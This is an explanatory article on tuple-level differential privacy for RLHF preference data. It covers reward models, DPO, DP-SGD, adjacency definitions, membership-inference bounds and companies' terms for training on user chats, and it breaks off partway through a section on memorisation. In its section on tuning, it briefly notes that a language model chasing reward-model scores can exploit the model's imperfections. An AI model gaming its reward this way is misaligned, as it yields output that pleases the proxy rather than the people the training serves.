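# Tuple-level differential privacy for preference data in RLHF

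## Preference data, alignment training and differential privacy

Tuple-level differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect a language model tuned on human preferences. The records come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods in which people compare pairs of responses and training then pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Each record holds a prompt, two responses and a judgement. The limit covers the record's text as well as the judgement, because the prompt may come from a real person and describe that person's illness, debts or divorce.

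RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists two other parts: imitation of good answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Preference data is used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact and caution. It takes the form of comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

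### The preference tuple and its authors

A preference tuple, written (x, a1, a2, y), is one such record. Here is an invented one.

| Part | Content | Author |
|---|---|---|
| x, the prompt | "I'm 52 and have taken lithium for nineteen years. My kidney results are slipping and my psychiatrist wants to switch me to valproate. I drive the school bus in a small town. Can I keep working during the switch?" | End user |
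| a1, first response | "Many people do, but valproate can make you drowsy in the first weeks. Ask your psychiatrist whether to stop driving while the doses change." | Language model |
| a2, second response | "Valproate is a common alternative to lithium. You should be fine to drive." | Language model |
| y, the label | a1 is better | Annotator |

The end user is the person whose circumstances the prompt describes. The annotator is the person who chose between the responses, and may never have met the end user. A model wrote a1 and a2, but both repeat facts that the driver supplied.

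Real datasets fill these roles in different ways. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer has a model produce two responses and then asks annotators or end users to pick one. Sometimes the same person writes the prompts and judges the responses. Lambert reproduces an early Anthropic interface in which a labeller converses with the model and judges its replies, and a ChatGPT screen that showed an ordinary user two completions side by side. Whether these choices are used for training or only for evaluation depends on the product. By contrast, the prompts in a well-known summarisation dataset are public Reddit posts, and in many popular open datasets a strong AI model replaces the annotator.

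Trainers commonly include all the earlier turns of a conversation in the prompt x, so it can be much longer than a single question. The label y is usually one bit. Some annotators grade their preference on an eight-point scale, but trainers then reduce the grade to "a1" or "a2".

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the preference data behind commercial models resembles the bus driver's record. Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the process and, as of 2026, knows of no open model whose makers released all their human preference data along with their collection methods.

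### From comparisons to a tuned model

Training needs to turn verdicts into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response to a prompt has a hidden score r(x, a), and that the chance of an annotator preferring a1 depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(a1 preferred) = σ(r(x, a1) − r(x, a2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

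Suppose the cautious answer to the bus driver scores 2.0 and the breezy one 0.8. The gap is 1.2 and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so roughly 77 annotators in 100 would choose the cautious answer. Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same result, since only the gap enters the formula. The formula is an approximation because people's preferences drift and people disagree with one another, but Lambert says it often works well.

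Nobody observes the hidden scores. A reward model estimates them. To build one, a developer typically takes a pretrained language model, removes its output layer and attaches a small "head" that returns a single number for a prompt and response. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded verdicts likely. For a tuple whose annotator chose a1, the loss (the quantity that training tries to shrink) is

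−log σ(r(x, a1) − r(x, a2)).

With the scores above, the loss is 0.26 if the annotator picked the cautious answer and 1.46 if the annotator picked the breezy one. A less likely verdict also changes the parameters more. In the simplest kind of reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model extracts from the text. The gradient from one tuple is then the difference between the two responses' features, multiplied by the probability the model gave to the other verdict, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) derives this form. This matters for privacy because the gradient depends on the prompt and both responses, while the label determines only its sign and scale.

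The next step tunes the language model itself to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that chases its scores can drift into text that exploits the imperfections. Developers therefore hold the tuned model near a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before preference training. Writing π for the tuned model's response probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's, they maximise

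average of r(x, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved and β sets the price of moving them. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see what β does, suppose that the two answers to the bus driver are the only possible ones and that the reference model gives them equal probability. At β = 1, the tuned model gives the cautious answer 77% of the time. At β = 4 that drops to 57%, close to the reference model's 50%, and at β = 0.25 it rises to 99%.

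The formula is impractical to compute for real language because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Reinforcement learning is one way to avoid computing this sum. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them with the reward model and updates the language model in small steps.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both the reward model and the sampling. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, a) = β log(π*(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt go into the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the language model's own probabilities. For a tuple whose annotator chose a1, it is

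−log σ( β log[π(a1 | x)/π_ref(a1 | x)] − β log[π(a2 | x)/π_ref(a2 | x)] ).

At the start of training, the tuned model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of a1 and halves that of a2, the loss falls to 0.63.

DPO is simpler to run than PPO, and developers use it widely. Jiang and colleagues cite its use in several production-scale models and in OpenAI's fine-tuning service for its GPT-4.1 series. Based on several published comparisons, Lambert rates DPO slightly below reinforcement learning in quality. DPO updates the language model's weights directly from the content of every tuple, with no reward model in between.

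Best-of-N selection leaves the language model's weights unchanged but requires generating N responses for every answer. The reference model generates the responses to a new prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.3, 1.9, −0.5 and 1.1, the user sees the second.

### Differential privacy

Each of these procedures takes in a dataset and puts out something that a developer might release, such as a reward model or a tuned language model. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one unit. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

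P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The definition of differential privacy allows the protected unit to be a row of a table, a single label or everything one person ever contributed. This choice determines which datasets count as adjacent, and therefore what the guarantee means.

S can be any event that an outsider might care about, such as "the released model links school bus drivers with lithium". Suppose that event has a 1% chance when a particular unit is missing from the data. With ε = 0.1, adding the unit can raise the chance to at most about 1.1%, plus δ. With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7%, plus δ. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee barely limits the event's probability. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023) reports that analysts typically choose ε below 1 for simple statistics such as averages, while deep learning practitioners usually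 accept values up to 10.

The slack δ needs to be very small. Ponomareva and colleagues illustrate why with a worst-case procedure that exposes each record outright with probability δ. With 100,000 records and δ = 0.00001, it would expose one record on average, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records. The Gaussian noise common in machine learning fails more gradually, because a somewhat looser bound still holds when the ε bound does not.

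Three rules determine the privacy guarantee of a system built from differentially private parts. Under post-processing, any computation on a private output keeps the original guarantee if it does not use the data again, so a developer can run best-of-N with a private reward model any number of times without weakening the guarantee. Under sequential composition, the ε and δ values of procedures that use the same data add up. For example, training a reward model at ε = 2 and then running a policy step on the same tuples at ε = 3 gives a total of ε = 5. Under parallel composition, procedures that use disjoint parts of the data have a total ε equal to the largest individual value, so the total would be 3 if the two steps used separate halves of the tuples.

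### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the trainer draws a small batch of records, computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) modified this step to make it private, and the resulting method, DP-SGD, is still the standard.

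For example, suppose a model has two parameters and a batch has four records. The trainer computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, here 1, to that length, keeping its direction.

| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
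| 4 | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) |

The clipped gradients sum to (2.7, 1.0). The trainer adds Gaussian noise to each coordinate, with a standard deviation equal to C times a "noise multiplier". With a multiplier of 1, a typical draw might be (−0.5, 0.9), which makes the noisy sum (2.2, 1.9). Dividing by the batch size of four gives (0.55, 0.475). At a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves the parameters by (−0.055, −0.0475).

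Without record 1, the clipped sum would have been (2.1, 0.2). That is one unit away from the original sum, the most that clipping at C allows one record to shift it. The noisy sum (2.2, 1.9) is about 2.5 times as likely with record 1 in the batch as without it, so someone who saw it would have only weak evidence that the record was there. Other noise draws would give different ratios, and δ allows for the few that are much larger.

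Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy. Clipping cut record 1's contribution by four fifths, which shifted the average away from its true direction. This is a particular problem for DPO, whose gradients have no natural upper bound. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in each coordinate of the average. In a batch of 400 it would be 0.0025, which is why private training favours large batches, although a larger batch also samples each record more often, which uses more of the privacy budget.

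Comparing noise multipliers across papers requires checking whether each paper adds noise before or after averaging. Abadi and colleagues add noise to the sum and then divide, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes the same procedure. Cho and Sun's formula adds the noise to the average, so the same multiplier means far more noise.

A full training run repeats the step thousands of times, and each repetition adds to the privacy loss. Adding up the losses from each step would give a total too large to be useful. Much of the contribution of Abadi and colleagues was a tighter bound on the total, which uses the shape of Gaussian noise and the random choice of batches. For 10,000 steps, each sampling 1% of the data with a noise multiplier of 4 and δ at 0.00001, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26. The best general-purpose composition theorem of the time gave 9.34 for the same run.

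### Who is trusted

The organisation that runs DP-SGD holds the raw tuples, computes the raw gradients and adds the noise itself. This is the central model of differential privacy. NIST's post *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* describes the model's assumption that the party holding the data will not look at it directly, share it or suffer a break-in. If an intruder reaches the server, differential privacy offers no help, because it protects only the procedure's output.

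Everyone who receives the output is untrusted. Abadi and colleagues assume an adversary who knows exactly how training worked, can inspect every parameter of the released model and may have written all the other records in the dataset. The accounting for DP-SGD treats the whole sequence of noisy gradients as public. By post-processing, the same guarantee covers intermediate versions of the model, the final weights and any text the model later generates.

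In the local model, which is stricter, each person adds noise to their own data before sending it. NIST notes that this takes far more noise in total and that machine learning seldom uses it. With preference tuples, a problem arises before any noise is added, because somebody has to read the prompt to judge the answers. The annotator who preferred a1 read the bus driver's question in full. Developers often collect these judgements through outside data companies, so the trusted side can include those companies and their workers as well as the developer's own staff.

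## The definition of tuple-level privacy

Write a preference dataset as D = (t₁, …, tₙ), where each tᵢ is one tuple (x, a1, a2, y). Let D′ be any dataset of the same length that differs from D in exactly one position. A procedure M has tuple-level (ε, δ) privacy if the general inequality of differential privacy holds for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

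Cho and Sun introduced the term "tuple-level" in March 2026. In their definition, the datasets are at Hamming distance one, which means they differ in a single entry.

The new entry can be anything. In one D′, a question about sourdough replaces the bus driver's entire record. In another, the driver takes an antidepressant instead of lithium and everything else stays the same. In a third, only the label changes, from a1 to a2. The released model must be nearly as likely under each D′ as under the original dataset, so studying the model does little to help someone tell these datasets apart. Because the new entry may differ only in its label, tuple-level privacy implies label-level privacy at the same ε. The reverse doesn't hold, because a label-level guarantee treats the text as public.

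Tuple-level privacy protects each row of the dataset individually. If one person's conversations produced four rows, the guarantee for all four together is weaker than the stated ε.

### Older and newer names

Researchers who ran DP-SGD on preference data with each tuple as one record were providing tuple-level privacy before it had that name, because they limited the combined effect of a tuple's text and label on the model. The general literature calls this example-level, instance-level or record-level privacy. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018), for instance, describes the original DP-SGD work as "example-level" and contrasts it with user-level privacy, which covers everything one person contributed.

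Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, give this protection no special name. Their adjacent datasets "differ by a single entry", and each entry holds a prompt and two responses, with the preferred one first. Jiang and colleagues (August 2026) call the same protection "triplet-level". They also use the order of the responses to record which one was preferred, so their entries have three items instead of Cho and Sun's four but contain the same information.

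A paper's definition of adjacent datasets is a safer guide to what it protects than the terms "label-level" and "tuple-level". Cho and Sun cite two earlier papers, one by Chowdhury and colleagues and one by Yulian Wu and colleagues, as examples of label-level privacy in their introduction and of tuple-level privacy a few pages later.

### Replacing a tuple or leaving it out

The term "tuple-level" does not fully specify the privacy definition. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) separates the unit of privacy, here a tuple, from the way two datasets may differ by one unit, for which there are three common choices.

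| Relation | The other dataset | Size | What the observer tries to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add/remove | Lacks the driver's tuple | n − 1 | Whether the tuple was there |
| Zero-out | Has a blank in its place | n | Whether the tuple was there |
| Replacement | Has some other tuple in its place | n | What the tuple contained |

Add/remove is the most popular adjacency definition. The desfontain.es page *A glossary of differential privacy terms* also lists it as "unbounded" differential privacy. One reason for its popularity, according to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), is that it matches the position of a person deciding whether to opt out of training. It also suits the mathematics of random batches. But it makes the size of the dataset private information, which complicates the analysis. Zero-out avoids this problem and gives an ε with essentially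 the same meaning.

Replacement keeps the dataset's size fixed and public. A procedure that prints the exact number of tuples is therefore perfectly private (ε = 0) under replacement but has no finite ε under add/remove. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) uses replacement for its main method, which leaves the number of records in each class exposed. To reach an add/remove guarantee, it also adds noise to those counts, which uses part of the privacy budget. For preference data, the difference between the two definitions is usually harmless, since developers who publish their methods tend to state the number of tuples anyway.

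Replacement is the more demanding relation in every other respect. In the four-record batch used earlier to illustrate DP-SGD, leaving out record 1 moved the clipped sum by one unit. Replacing record 1, whose clipped gradient is (0.6, 0.8), with a record that has the opposite gradient, (−0.6, −0.8), moves the sum from (2.7, 1.0) to (1.5, −0.6), a distance of two units. The noisy sum in that example was about 2.5 times as likely with record 1 as without it, and it is about 17 times as likely with record 1 as with the replacement.

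An add/remove guarantee still implies a replacement guarantee, because a swap is a removal followed by an addition. Let D⁻ be the dataset with the driver's tuple removed and nothing put in its place. Applying the add/remove bound twice gives

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D⁻) ∈ S] + δ

≤ e^ε · (e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ) + δ

= e^(2ε) · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

So (ε, δ) under add/remove becomes at most (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under replacement. Summaries of this result often mention the doubling of ε and leave out the growth of δ, which matters. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, give the exact relation for Gaussian noise:

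δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is the largest possible shift divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Consider a single training step on the full dataset with a noise multiplier of 1, so that μ is 1 under add/remove and 2 under replacement. At δ = 0.00001, the formula gives ε ≈ 4.4 under add/remove and ε ≈ 10.0 under replacement, which is more than double. If δ is allowed to grow to about 0.0008, as the general conversion requires, the conversion guarantees ε ≈ 8.8 and the exact formula gives 7.7. The general rule is safe but loose, and Pradhan and colleagues recommend computing the replacement figure directly.

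Replacing a tuple can also affect more of a training pipeline than removing one. Gao and Yang sort the private tuples into clusters and train a reward model on each. They argue that modifying one data point affects only one cluster, so privacy loss doesn't accumulate across clusters. This is correct for adding or removing a tuple, but a replacement with different text may fall in a different cluster. One cluster then loses a tuple while another gains one, and the privacy loss is again up to twice as large.

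### The budgets that Cho and Sun report

Cho and Sun define adjacency by replacement, but they use Opacus, an open-source library for private training, to calculate the noise level. They supply a target ε and δ, the number of epochs, the clipping length and a sampling scheme in which each tuple enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Opacus returns the noise level that meets the target.

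*Opacus* (Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the library, defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ "in at most one sample", which fits either relation. But Pradhan and colleagues name Opacus as one of many libraries whose accounting assumes add/remove. Add/remove is also the default in the dp-accounting library, and *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) calls it common practice for reported privacy parameters.

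The budgets in Cho and Sun's language-model experiment are therefore add/remove budgets. Under their paper's replacement definition, the general conversion guarantees only the following.

| Target ε, add/remove (δ = 1 × 10⁻⁵) | Guaranteed ε, replacement | δ, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 4 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

This changes how strong the protection is in absolute terms, but it doesn't affect the comparison between methods, because every method got its noise from the same library at the same target. The figures in the left-hand column apply if the concern is whether the bus driver's tuple was in the training data. The weaker limits on the right apply if an employer already knows that the driver's conversation was used and wants to know what it revealed.

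Pradhan and colleagues show that the difference occurs in trained models and isn't just the result of a loose proof. They trained thousands of models, half with a chosen record and half with a substitute designed to pull the gradients the opposite way, and measured how well an observer could tell the two groups apart. When they fine-tuned the last layer of an image model, the measured leakage exceeded the add/remove ε but stayed within the ε computed for replacement. They found the same for a linear layer trained on a frozen text encoder, which is close to Cho and Sun's linear reward head on a frozen language model.

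The effect weakened when each batch sampled a smaller share of the data. Cho and Sun's batches hold 64 of 32,000 tuples, or 0.2%, so an attack of this kind on their reward model would probably fall well short of the limit. But the guarantee is about the worst case, for which the replacement figure is correct.

### ε as a limit on changing someone's mind

Suppose an observer knows every tuple in the dataset except one and is weighing two possibilities for it, t and t′. The observer has some prior odds, then sees the released model and updates by Bayes' rule:

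new odds = old odds × P[output given t] / P[output given t′].

With δ = 0, the definition keeps that last ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The release can therefore multiply or divide the observer's odds by at most e^ε, whatever the observer believed beforehand. Jiang and colleagues prove this for an observer who knows the text and tries to guess the label. The same argument works for a whole tuple.

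An observer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the driver's tuple was in the training data starts with odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 1 under add/remove, those odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of 23%, or fall to no less than 1 to 24.5, about 4%. At ε = 4, the probability can rise to at most 86%.

The limit is more reassuring when there are many possible answers. If the observer knows the driver's tuple is in the data but considers 1,000 medicines equally likely to be the one it mentions, the prior chance of lithium is 0.1%. Seeing the model can raise that to at most 0.7% at a replacement ε of 2 and about 5% at an ε of 4, even though an ε of 4 can nearly settle a yes-or-no question. If the observer has already narrowed the list to two drugs, the limit is only as reassuring as it is for a yes-or-no question.

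### The best possible membership test

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular tuple was in the training data. A test computes a score from the released model and returns "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold. Its true positive rate, T, is the chance of a "yes" when the tuple was in the data, and its false positive rate, F, is the chance of a "yes" when it was not. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and plotting T against F for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. It equals the chance that a model trained with the tuple gets a higher score than a model trained without it.

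Differential privacy puts a ceiling over this curve. Let S be the set of outputs for which the test answers "yes". With δ = 0, the definition says directly that

T ≤ e^ε · F.

The definition also applies to the outputs for which the test answers "no", and with the roles of the two datasets exchanged. This gives 1 − F ≤ e^ε · (1 − T), or

T ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − F).

Pradhan and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Peter Kairouz and colleagues with describing privacy in terms of these two error rates. The first limit is a steep line rising from (0, 0), and the second is a shallow line ending at (1, 1). They cross where F = 1/(1 + e^ε) and T = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

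To find the largest possible area, write a for e^ε and add up the area beneath the two lines. The triangle on the left has area ½ · a/(1 + a)². The shape on the right is a/(1 + a) wide, and its average height is ½ · (1 + 2a)/(1 + a). Together they come to

½ · [a + a(1 + 2a)]/(1 + a)² = a/(1 + a) = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

No test can exceed this bound, however much computing power it uses and whatever else its author knows about the data. The bound can't be lowered in general, because a procedure that satisfies the definition reaches it exactly. This procedure checks whether the tuple is in the data and reports "present" or "absent", and it gives the correct answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

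| ε | Largest area under the ROC curve | Largest T when F is 1% | Highest belief starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 55% | 86% |

The third column matters to an attacker who wants to accuse people with confidence. At ε = 2, a test with a false positive rate of 1% detects at most about 7 of every 100 tuples that were in the data, even though the area can be as high as 0.88.

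The table also shows what the doubling under replacement means in practice. At Cho and Sun's target of ε = 1, a test for the presence of a tuple has a ceiling of 0.73. A test to distinguish two possible versions of the same tuple has the ceiling for ε = 2, which is 0.88. Jiang and colleagues ran DP-SGD at ε = 16 as a baseline, where the ceiling is 0.9999999. An attack on that model may still do badly, but the privacy guarantee gives no practical reason to expect that.

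A small positive δ barely changes these areas. With δ included, the same geometry gives a ceiling of 1 − (1 − δ)²/(1 + e^ε). At δ = 0.00001, this differs from the ceiling at δ = 0 only from the fifth decimal place onward.

### What δ permits

A small δ can still allow a tuple to be published in full, which is much worse than a slightly better membership test. A version of the worst-case procedure from Ponomareva and colleagues only publishes tuples word for word, each independently with probability δ. This procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Changing one tuple affects the output only if that tuple is published, which happens with probability δ, so the probability of any event changes by at most δ.

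This procedure poses only a tiny risk to each person in the dataset, but the chance that it publishes at least one of the n tuples is about 1 − e^(−nδ). The values of δ in recent work on preference data seem less small when multiplied by n.

| Choice of δ | Average number published, nδ | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and Yang: 1/n | 1 | 63% |
| Cho and Sun's experiment: 10⁻⁵ with 32,000 tuples | 0.32 | 27% |
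| Jiang and colleagues' DP-SGD baseline: 1/(10n) | 0.1 | 10% |
| Cho and Sun's theory: 1/n², with 32,000 tuples | 0.00003 | 0.003% |

Only the last row clearly meets the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n. Cho and Sun's theoretical analysis suggests a δ of n^(−k) with k at least 2, which is about one in a billion for their 32,000 tuples, but their experiment uses a value about 10,000 times larger. For their target of ε = 1, the conversion to replacement raises δ further, to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is above 1/n.

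None of these methods behaves like the publishing procedure when δ is made smaller. For the publishing procedure, no ε is large enough once δ drops below the chance of publication, because the driver's tuple makes possible an event that was impossible without it. With Gaussian noise, some finite ε is large enough for every positive δ. For example, the single training step with a noise multiplier of 1 satisfies add/remove privacy with ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and with ε ≈ 6.2 at δ = 10⁻⁹. The reported ε for the same step therefore depends on the choice of δ, so two papers' values of ε are comparable only if their values of δ are comparable too.

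Cho and Sun explain δ as a small probability that the ε bound fails, which is a useful first approximation. With Gaussian noise, however, the bound fails with a probability greater than δ. In the same training step, the output's likelihood ratio exceeds e^4.4 about 5 times in 100,000, while δ is 1 in 100,000. δ is smaller because it weights each violation by its size, and most of the violations are slight. In the publishing procedure, every violation is total, so δ is exactly the probability that a given person's tuple appears in full.

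## The argument from health, legal and financial prompts

Cho and Sun defend tuple-level privacy as a way to protect the end user. They argue that a label mostly exposes the annotator, while the text of a record can expose the person who asked the question.

1. Preference tuples can come from people describing their own illness, legal dispute or debts.
2. Such text can identify its author without a name.
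3. Preference training can leak training text, or reveal that a record was in the training data.
4. So the text needs protection, and the single interaction is the natural unit for it.

### Where the prompts come from

The datasets that researchers use to test private training give the first premise almost no support. Anthropic built HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used, by paying crowdworkers to chat with its models and pick the better of two replies. Some workers asked for help with tasks they chose, and others tried to provoke harmful answers. A worker may have mentioned a real illness, but the job didn't require it. The prompts in TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, are Reddit posts. Many come from a relationship advice forum and are as frank as what people tell a chatbot, but the people who wrote them had already made them public. Volunteers wrote the prompts in a third dataset, OpenAssistant.

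Gao and Yang begin with the health details that real prompts may disclose, then run their experiments on these three datasets. Cho and Sun begin with a Parkinson's patient and test on HH-RLHF. Both papers use such datasets because nobody can release real patients' chats as a benchmark. Their experiments therefore measure how much privacy protection reduces performance, but can't show that anyone needed the protection.

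The terms on which companies collect chats provide better evidence. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on their users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Developers may train on health information that users disclose in chats and on files that they upload.

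Rating a reply can make a conversation available for training when the user had otherwise kept it out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if someone who has opted out of training gives a reply a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Under similar terms in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. According to the privacy FAQ for Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (last updated August 2026), if a user has turned off activity saving but submits feedback, Google receives the last 24 hours of chats, along with uploads and data from connected apps. Trained reviewers read this material, and Google may keep it for three years and use it to develop machine learning.

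Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, object that companies treat a small gesture as broad consent. They reproduce a ChatGPT screen where the conversation is recorded when the user picks one of two responses. That single choice provides all four parts of a preference tuple, with the end user as annotator. A thumbs up applies to only one response, so a developer would have to generate a second one to make a tuple.

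These documents establish what companies may do but not their actual practice, such as the share of rated conversations that end up in preference training. OpenAI also states that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets, but doesn't say how much remains.

OpenAI weakened its privacy terms for health data during 2026. When it introduced a separate health space in January, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations held there. In July it extended the feature to ordinary chats, and in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) it made the same promise for any conversation that uses connected medical records, whatever the user's training setting. Under the *Health Privacy Notice* dated 19 November, OpenAI still doesn't train its foundation models on the synced records themselves, but it may use conversations that refer to them to improve its models,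 depending on the user's settings.

According to the July announcement, more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Many of their questions must disclose little, such as how much protein an egg contains, so the figure is not a count of disclosures. Among people with access to the separate health space, over 70% of health conversations took place outside it, which suggests that a developer can't easily isolate sensitive prompts by topic.

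The evidence for legal and financial prompts is less direct. Google warns Gemini users not to rely on it for "legal, financial, or other professional help", which suggests that some users ask for such help. An uploaded file could be a lease or a tax return. Google's feedback data can also include content from connected apps, so rating an answer about an overdue bill might add the email with the bill attached to that data. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, so client files that law firms and banks enter through business accounts are less likely to be in its training data. A client who describes the same dispute in a personal account may still end up in that data.

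The first premise requires only that such tuples can arise, which they can under current terms. Only the developers know how common they are.

### A patient without a name

Cho and Sun's example of a sensitive record is a question from a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago. The engineer has hand tremors and sleeps badly. A neurologist has suggested switching from Azilect, a Parkinson's drug, to a dopamine agonist, which mimics the brain chemical the disease depletes. The engineer has read that dopamine agonists can impair impulse control, and asks how often the switch succeeds in similar patients.

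The prompt contains no name or address, but Cho and Sun argue that it contains quasi-identifiers, details that don't identify anyone on their own but may do so in combination. They don't quantify this, but a rough calculation shows how it works. The Bay Area has nearly 8 million residents. The shares below are guesses chosen for easy arithmetic, and the calculation assumes the details are independent.

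| Detail | Assumed share | Expected number of other people who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the Bay Area | | 8,000,000 |
| Is 35 | 1.5% | 120,000 |
| Is a software engineer | 5% | 6,000 |
| Has Parkinson's disease | 1 in 20,000 | 0.3 |
| Has had the diagnosis for two years and takes Azilect | 1 in 5 | 0.06 |

If the expected number of other matches is 0.06, there is about a 94% chance that nobody else fits. Even if the true number is ten times larger, the engineer is more likely than not to be the only one. The diagnosis narrows the candidates most, from 6,000 people to fewer than one. A question about hay fever from the same engineer would leave a thousand or more.

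Even when a prompt matches only one person, an observer needs some overlapping knowledge to put a name to it. A stranger could not look the engineer up, because there is no public list of people with Parkinson's disease. A colleague may know a 35-year-old engineer whose hands shake, and would learn the diagnosis and the drug. A health insurer already has the age, address, diagnosis and prescriptions, and would learn that the patient is worried about impulse control. The colleague and the insurer would identify the engineer from partly different details, so a developer could not make the record safe from both by deleting a fixed list of words.

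Legal prompts can be easier to match to a person than medical ones because many courts publish their records. Someone who describes an eviction hearing, the month it took place and the reason the landlord gave may be describing a case that anyone can find. Many financial prompts are much harder to match, since tens of thousands of people could truthfully write that they owe $9,000 on two credit cards.

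This limits what the companies' precautions can achieve. Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. Both measures make it harder for staff to see whose chat they are reading, but they leave the patient's words in place. Deleting personal details from the text would better protect the patient's identity, but it would also damage the data. The patient's age makes this Parkinson's case unusual, and an annotator who couldn't see it would have trouble judging the answers.

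### What the responses and the label give away

Deleting the prompt and keeping the rest of the tuple would not solve the problem. In Cho and Sun's example, the first response alone would reveal the diagnosis and an approximate age, because it refers to patients in their thirties with early-onset Parkinson's. It also names Azilect and the proposed replacement, and describes the concern about impulse control as valid. It does not give the job or the place, so at the rate assumed above, more than 2,000 of the roughly 45 million people in their thirties in the United States would fit the description. The second response is vaguer and mentions only Parkinson's disease, a neurologist and a possible change of medication.

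A response can also add information to the record. The bus driver in the earlier example mentioned nineteen years on lithium but no diagnosis. Doctors prescribe lithium most often for bipolar disorder, so a model might well answer with advice for people with that condition. The record would then contain a diagnosis that the driver did not provide.

What the label reveals depends on who chose it. If the engineer preferred the first response, which treats the switch as a common strategy, to the second, which defers to the neurologist, an observer might infer that the engineer is inclined to switch or is tired of being sent back to the doctor. If a hired annotator made the same choice, an observer would learn something about the annotator's taste but nothing about the patient.

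### Evidence that training data comes back out

This argument matters only if text from the training data ends up in something outsiders can see. The most direct test on preference data is *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024), which used 6,554 Python programs written by a large model as training data in several ways. A program counted as memorised if the trained model, given the surrounding code, completed it almost character for character and a control model that had never seen the program did not. The control was needed because a competent model can guess many lines of code without having memorised them.

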